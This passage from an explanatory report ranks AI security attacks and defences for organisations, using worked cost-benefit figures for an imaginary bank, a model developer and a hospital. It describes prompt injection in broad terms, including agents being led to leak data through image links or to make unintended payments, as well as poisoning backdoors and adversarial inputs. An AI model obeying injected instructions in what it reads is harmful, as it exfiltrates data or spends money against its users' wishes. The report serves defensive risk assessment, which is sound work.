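| ImageNet, Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 79% | 60% | 4 of 255 |

ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories, so it is closer to real use. Later in 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported slightly higher accuracy under attack, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, by modifying models that others had already trained. An ordinary model gets almost every image wrong under such attacks.

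Adversarial training is still not enough for an important decision. If 26% of altered images fool the model and an attacker can submit four different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.74⁴), assuming the attempts are independent. The figures also apply only to small changes of the kind used in training, and may not carry over to a sticker on a road. Adversarial training is a useful addition for companies that train their own image models, but an independent check should come first.

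### Measures that cover several attacks

Some measures appear under several attack types, although each leaves gaps:

| Measure | Reduces the harm or chance of | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions for agents and software | Prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, poisoned models with tools | Copying a model through normal use |
| Control over who can change data and models | Poisoning, some supply-chain attacks | Adversarial inputs |
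| Less stored and reachable data | Prompt injection, recovery of training data | Payment fraud by deepfake |
| Limits on requests | Copying a model, repeated attacks on inputs | An attack that needs one attempt |
| Separate approval for important actions | Deepfakes, prompt injection, adversarial inputs | Anything that leaks data without an approval step |

OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate free guide to AI security, recommends most of these defences, including restricting access, setting rate limits, using less data and keeping human oversight. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA's announcement lists privilege escalation, in which a system or attacker gains more access than intended, among the new risks.

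Agreement among authorities is weaker evidence for a defence than a measured reduction in harm. IBM found that most organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, but that finding does not measure how much such controls reduce harm. The CaMeL experiments are better evidence because they compare the same agents on the same tasks with and without a restriction, but they cover only prompt injection and were run only on benchmarks.

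A company can test a defence on its own system by running the same attacks with and without it. Gavish describes how Google does this with simulated attacks. A smaller company could plant 100 harmless injections in a test mailbox, count how many lead to a forbidden action, then remove a permission and repeat the test. It should also run 100 ordinary tasks each time to see how many stop working when the permission is removed.

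## Ranking the attacks and defences for one organisation

The table below combines the earlier estimates for a medium-sized company that rents its model, runs an e-mail agent and has ordinary defences. Low risk means an expected annual loss under $10,000, medium means $10,000 to $100,000, and high means more than $100,000. The brackets give the confidence in each entry.

| Attack | Risk level | Worst plausible loss | Detection difficulty | First-line defence |
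|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Medium to high (low) | $10 million | Moderate to hard (moderate) | Limit tools, permissions and output destinations (moderate) |
| Supply-chain attack | Medium (low) | $10 million | Moderate (low) | Pin versions and verify signatures (high for altered files, otherwise low) |
| Deepfake | Low to medium (low) | $25 million | Hard (moderate) | Confirm payments and credential resets through a known channel (low) |
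| Poisoning | Low (moderate) | Not established | Hard (moderate) | Limit what the model can do; if the company trains a model, control who can add data (low) |
| Extraction | Low (moderate) | Small, as the company has no model of its own | Moderate to hard (low) | Keep sensitive data out of any training (high); if the company sells a model, verify accounts and limit queries (low) |
| Adversarial input | Low (low) | $100,000 per accepted input | Hard (high for small changes to images, otherwise low) | Add an independent check before consequential decisions (low to moderate) |

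These are the main reasons for the entries:

| Attack | Risk level | Detection difficulty | First-line defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Anyone can e-mail the agent and try again | Detectors catch familiar wording, but adaptive attacks beat them | Limits the harm even if the agent obeys the attacker |
| Supply-chain attack | The company installs outside components, and such attacks have hit thousands of firms | A trusted hash reveals an altered file, but new malicious code can pass a scan | A swapped file fails the check |
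| Deepfake | A 1% to 10% chance of losing the FBI's average of $224,000 comes to about $2,000 to $22,000 a year | People do little better than guessing | Nobody has to judge the voice |
| Poisoning | The company trains no model | It cannot inspect the model it rents | A backdoor can do less without tools |
| Extraction | There is no model to copy | Owners can find large campaigns but miss small leaks | A model cannot repeat data it never received |
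| Adversarial input | Few people gain by fooling this agent | Attackers who know a detector can evade it | One wrong answer is not enough |

Most of the risk levels are judgements, because the ranges for likelihood and loss are too wide to give a useful expected loss. For prompt injection, a 1% annual chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10 a year, while a 10% annual chance of losing $10 million is $1 million a year. The evidence is good enough to separate the first three attacks from the last three, but not to put the first three in order.

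### A bank with invented figures

An organisation can improve on a general table because it knows its own payments, records and permissions. The bank in this example and all its figures are imaginary.

The bank first decides which attacks apply to it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* lists questions for this, such as who trains the model and whether it can trigger actions. It points out that a company doesn't need protection against model inversion if its training data isn't sensitive, yet many companies pay for it anyway. It also treats indirect prompt injection as only a theoretical threat if a company is concerned solely about leaks and its system cannot send data to an attacker. But an image link can carry data out, as in EchoLeak, so a company should check for such routes before it rules out the attack.

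The bank then describes each remaining attack as a specific event. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) builds such a description from an asset, a threat, a weakness and a consequence. For deepfakes, the bank might write that a fraudster with a cloned voice (threat) gets a clerk to send money from the supplier account (asset), because staff accept changes of bank details by telephone (weakness), and the bank loses $2 million (consequence). It is much easier to estimate how often this would happen than how often deepfake attacks in general would.

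| Attack | Successful attacks per year | Loss per attack | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 0.3 | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.5 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Supply-chain attack | 0.1 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Adversarial input | Estimated as a total | Estimated as a total | $50,000 |
| Extraction | Estimated as a total | Estimated as a total | $40,000 |
| Poisoning | Estimated as a total | Estimated as a total | $40,000 |

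The bank considers one defence against each of the three largest risks:

| Defence | Share of loss averted | Loss averted per year | Cost per year | Loss averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back rule for deepfakes | 80% | $480,000 | $50,000 | 9.6 |
| Pinning and signing for supply-chain attacks | 50% | $150,000 | $40,000 | 3.75 |
| Permission limits for prompt injection | 60% | $240,000 | $150,000 | 1.6 |

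Prompt injection is the second-largest risk, but its defence has the lowest priority because it costs far more than the other two. All three defences save more than they cost, so a bank with $240,000 to spend should buy them all.

A finance department may prefer the return on security investment, which is the loss averted minus the cost, divided by the cost. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) gives this as the traditional formula. This return is always one less than the loss averted per dollar spent, so the bank's three defences score 8.6, 2.75 and 0.6 and stay in the same order.

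For the three smallest risks, the expected loss limits what any defence is worth. Even a perfect defence against extraction would save only $40,000 a year, so a product priced at $60,000 a year would cost more than it saved. The bank can accept these risks unless one of them could cause a single loss large enough to threaten the bank.

### Choosing with a limited budget

Simulations support ranking defences by loss averted per dollar rather than attacks by risk. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) found that choosing by the size of the risk could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. He assumed that the defences did not affect one another and that the components of each risk were independent and evenly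 distributed.

Buying defences in ranked order can miss the best combination, even when there are only a few to choose from. Suppose the bank has $200,000. If it works down the list, it buys the call-back rule and pinning for $90,000, cannot afford the permission limits, and averts $630,000. If it buys the call-back rule and the permission limits instead, it spends the whole $200,000 and averts $720,000. Three defences have only eight possible combinations, so the bank can compare them all.

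The list also doesn't account for whether defences might fail together. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list does not give the best result when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated. Suppose each of two measures has an even chance of saving $200,000 and otherwise saves nothing. The bank has a 50% chance of saving nothing if both measures depend on the same overworked team and fail together, but a 25% chance if they fail independently. The average total saving is $200,000 either way, but a bank that wants to avoid a very bad year should prefer the independent pair.

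#### Is the expensive defence too expensive?

Stogner and Voicu also suggest a spending ceiling taken from a 2002 model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. In that model, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, because each further dollar prevents less loss than the one before. The bank's permission limits cost 37.5% of the expected loss from prompt injection, slightly above the ceiling.

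The bank need not reject them, since they still save $90,000 more than they cost. The model assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, but Stogner and Voicu point out that real security purchases are "lumpy". The ceiling is still a good reason to ask whether a cheaper version would avert most of the same loss. Suppose removing the agent's unnecessary tools costs $40,000 and averts 40% of the loss, or $160,000. The other $110,000 would avert only $80,000 more. The bank should buy the first part, which averts $4 of loss per dollar spent, and leave the rest.

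For a large project, the date on which a defence starts working may matter as much as its success rate, because the bank pays first and benefits later. If the full permission limits cost $450,000 at the start and work for three years, they avert $720,000 in losses. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those savings are worth about $597,000 today, so the bank still gains about $147,000. If installation takes a year and the bank counts only the two years that remain, the savings are worth about $379,000 and it loses about $71,000.

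### What the call-back rule leaves out

The bank's 80% figure applies only to fraud that a call to a known number would expose. The *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, from the Singapore Police Force, MAS and CSA, describes a type of scam in which fraudsters invite an employee to a video call with fake executives, then refer the employee to another fraudster posing as the company's lawyer. An employee who checks with that "lawyer" may believe they have verified the request. The advisory tells staff to use established communication channels, which is the most important part of the rule here.

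Fraudsters can also use deepfakes against a bank's customers and its automatic identity checks, where no employee can call anyone back. According to Crowe's *Deepfakes and the Changing Risk Landscape for Finance Institutions* (2025), an Indonesian lender reported in August 2024 that fraudsters had got past its checks on loan applicants. They used virtual-camera software to present AI-generated photographs as live video.

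If $150,000 of the bank's $600,000 deepfake loss came from attacks like this, the call-back rule would avert 80% of the other $450,000, or $360,000. That is $7.20 averted per dollar spent, so the rule would still rank first. The identity checks would need a separate defence, such as comparing the application with other records before the bank pays out a loan.

### Letting the agent make payments

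Now suppose the bank lets its agent make payments, and this raises the average loss per successful injection from $800,000 to $4 million. If successful attacks stay at 0.5 a year, the expected annual loss rises to $2 million, making prompt injection by far the largest risk.

The permission limits now avert $1.2 million a year, or $8 for each dollar spent. This moves them from third to second, just behind the call-back rule at $9.60 and ahead of pinning at $3.75. Again, the ranking alone doesn't determine how to spend a limited budget. A bank with $150,000 should buy the permission limits rather than the call-back rule and pinning, which together avert only $630,000.

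This assumes that the limits still avert 60% of the loss. They may avert less, because the bank can no longer remove the permission that causes the most harm. They still rank above pinning as long as they avert more than about 28% of the loss.

Signing the agent's payments would not solve the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates, which protect a transaction's details after signing. *Beyond the Mandate* explains that they do not protect the messages and tool results that influence the transaction before the agent gets authorisation. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) likewise explains that, in an earlier version of the protocol, an attacker who influences the agent's reasoning may cause it to produce a valid payment that the user did not intend.

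Requiring a person to confirm large payments would address the problem more directly. If this brought the average loss back to $800,000, it would prevent $1.6 million in losses a year, more than the permission limits would. The bank would give up some of the time it hoped to save, but it should estimate the cost of this option before buying the others.

### Repeating the example with ranges

A figure such as 0.5 attacks a year looks more certain than it is. The bank's experts might instead give a range for each annual loss that they are 90% sure contains the true value. In this example, the range for deepfakes runs from half the earlier figure to double it. The other two ranges are wider, from a quarter of the earlier figure to four times it, because there is less evidence on the costs of those attacks.

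| Attack | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Prompt injection, agent cannot pay | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Prompt injection, agent can pay | $500,000 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Supply-chain attack | $75,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |

All the ranges overlap, so no order among the three attacks is certain. But some orders are much more likely than others. If the estimates are independent and being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by it (a lognormal distribution), the chance that A is larger than B is

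Φ( ln(A ÷ B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here A and B are the middle values, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The spread s is ln(f) ÷ 1.645, where f is the high end divided by the middle value. For deepfakes, f is 2 and s is 0.42, while for prompt injection, f is 4 and s is 0.84. The chance that deepfakes cost more than prompt injection is Φ(0.41 ÷ 0.94), or about 67%.

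The same formula works for loss averted per dollar if the costs and the shares averted stay fixed:

| Ordering | Chance if the agent cannot pay | Chance if the agent can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes cost more than prompt injection | 67% | 10% |
| Prompt injection costs more than supply-chain attacks | 60% | 94% |
| Call-back rule averts more per dollar than permission limits | 97% | 58% |
| Call-back rule averts more per dollar than pinning | 84% | 84% |
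| Pinning averts more per dollar than permission limits | 76% | 26% |

Before the agent can make payments, the ranking of the risks is close to a guess, but the call-back rule is a fairly safe choice of first defence. Once the agent can make payments, prompt injection is very likely the largest risk. The call-back rule and the permission limits are then almost equally likely to be the best first defence, so the bank should start with whichever it can put in place sooner.

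Ranges this lopsided also have an average above their middle value, because a loss can exceed the middle by more than it can fall below it. For prompt injection before the agent can pay, the middle value is $400,000 and the average is about $570,000. The averages for the other two attacks are also higher than their middle values, but using averages changes neither order.

Uncertainty about how well the defences work has a limited effect on the ranking. With the original single figures, the call-back rule stays first as long as it averts more than 31% of deepfake losses. The permission limits could not overtake pinning even if they stopped every injection, because they would avert only about $2.70 of losses per dollar spent.

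The ranges also show which estimates are worth improving. The call-back rule pays for itself if deepfakes cost more than $62,500 a year, which is far below the low end of the range, so a better estimate would not change the decision. The permission limits pay for themselves only if the expected loss is above $250,000. Until the agent can make payments, there is about a 29% chance that the true loss is lower and the limits cost more than they save. Stogner and Voicu recommend spending on better information only where it could change a choice, which here means testing the agent with planted injections before paying for the full limits.

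For more complicated cases, a bank can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws a random value from each range thousands of times and counts how often each ranking appears. FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* notes that NIST's drafts on cyber risk also refer to this method. The simulation doesn't improve the ranges or provide new evidence.

### Counting detection only once

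Multiplying a bank's risk column by its detection column can exaggerate the differences between attacks. If the bank scores moderate detection difficulty as 2 and hard as 3, prompt injection gets 2.5 × $400,000 and supply-chain attacks get 2 × $300,000. Prompt injection then looks 67% larger than supply-chain attacks instead of 33% larger.

The multiplication is wrong because the loss figures already account for detection. The $800,000 loss per injection depends on how soon the bank's staff notice an attack and what they can still stop. If better monitoring reduced that loss to $600,000, the expected annual loss would fall from $400,000 to $300,000, with no further adjustment to the table.

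Because savings against the same attack overlap, better monitoring would also reduce the value of the permission limits, from $1.60 to $1.20 per dollar.

Detection difficulty is still useful as a separate column, both for choosing a first defence and for judging a low incident count.

### A model developer and a hospital

A company that trains and sells its own model would rank the same six attacks in a different order. Extraction ranks higher because the company has a model to copy, which may contain sensitive data. Poisoning ranks higher because the company controls the training data and could have kept the attacker out. A backdoor would also reach all of its customers.

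There is no published figure for the loss from a copied model, so the developer has to use its own sales forecast. It could estimate how many customers would leave for a cheaper copy and how soon its next model would make the copy outdated. For poisoning, OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* recommends making training reproducible and recording who handled the data. Deepfakes are no less likely, so a call-back rule, which is cheap, still belongs among the early steps.

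IBM found similar rates of security incidents in open-source and third-party AI deployments, and takes this to mean that whether a company builds or buys its AI is not the core problem. That may be true of the overall rate, but the two kinds of company could still suffer different attacks, because similar rates can have very different causes.

A hospital service that uses a model to read medical images needs to look more closely at adversarial inputs and supply-chain attacks. Whether an adversarial input is a real threat depends on who would gain from it. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis. Most patients want a correct answer, but one who hopes to claim compensation for a skin disease might want a false one. The hospital should also consider anyone else who can alter an image before it reaches the model, such as a clinic that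 earns more from a serious diagnosis.

ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* quotes a description of attacks on AI that are rare but can endanger lives, for example in medical diagnosis. An expected annual loss in dollars would not show that harm, so the hospital needs a separate scale for injury to patients. This fits NIST's (2025) advice to set priorities by the effect on an organisation's own objectives.

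The value of a human check depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a radiologist reads every scan without seeing the model's answer first, a false "normal" may do little damage. If the model decides which scans a radiologist reads today and which can wait a week, the same error could delay urgent treatment.

Supply-chain attacks matter because such a service often runs an outside supplier's model together with software that opens and converts images. The hospital has to verify both and keep them up to date, even though it did not train the model. It should also find out who is responsible for each part, since one product may combine a rented model with one that runs on the hospital's own computers.

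| Organisation | Attacks to examine first | Figure or fact it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Deepfakes and prompt injection | The largest payment a person or agent can make alone |
| Model developer | Extraction and poisoning | Sales it would lose to a copy, and who can change the training data |
| Hospital imaging service | Adversarial inputs and supply-chain attacks | What happens to a patient after a wrong answer |

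### Checking someone else's table

A reader can judge a finished table without repeating all this work, starting by checking whether it specifies the deployment, meaning the kind of system and what it can do. If the entry "prompt injection: critical" would stay the same even if the agent lost all its tools, the author has probably rated the attack by its name rather than by its risk to the system.

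The scale needs numbers, or at least definitions that two people would apply the same way. If "high" means anything above $250,000 a year, the bank whose agent makes payments would give the same rating to a $300,000 risk and a $2 million one.

The date of the evidence matters more than the date of the table, because a comparison from October 2026 may still depend on December 2024 tests of deepfake detectors, or on a model that its developer has since replaced. Some guides also change without a new edition. The OWASP AI Exchange updates its pages continuously, and its *Input threats* page was previously titled *Threats through use*. Anyone who quotes it should give the date they read it.

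A rating of detection difficulty should include the stage at which someone looks for the attack, and any detection rate should come with a false-alarm rate.

Finally, the reader should check whether the author admits uncertainty, with ranges, confidence levels or cells marked "not established". Nobody has published the loss from a copied model or a detection rate for deepfakes on ordinary business calls. If a table gives firm grades for both without new evidence, the reader should treat those grades as guesses.
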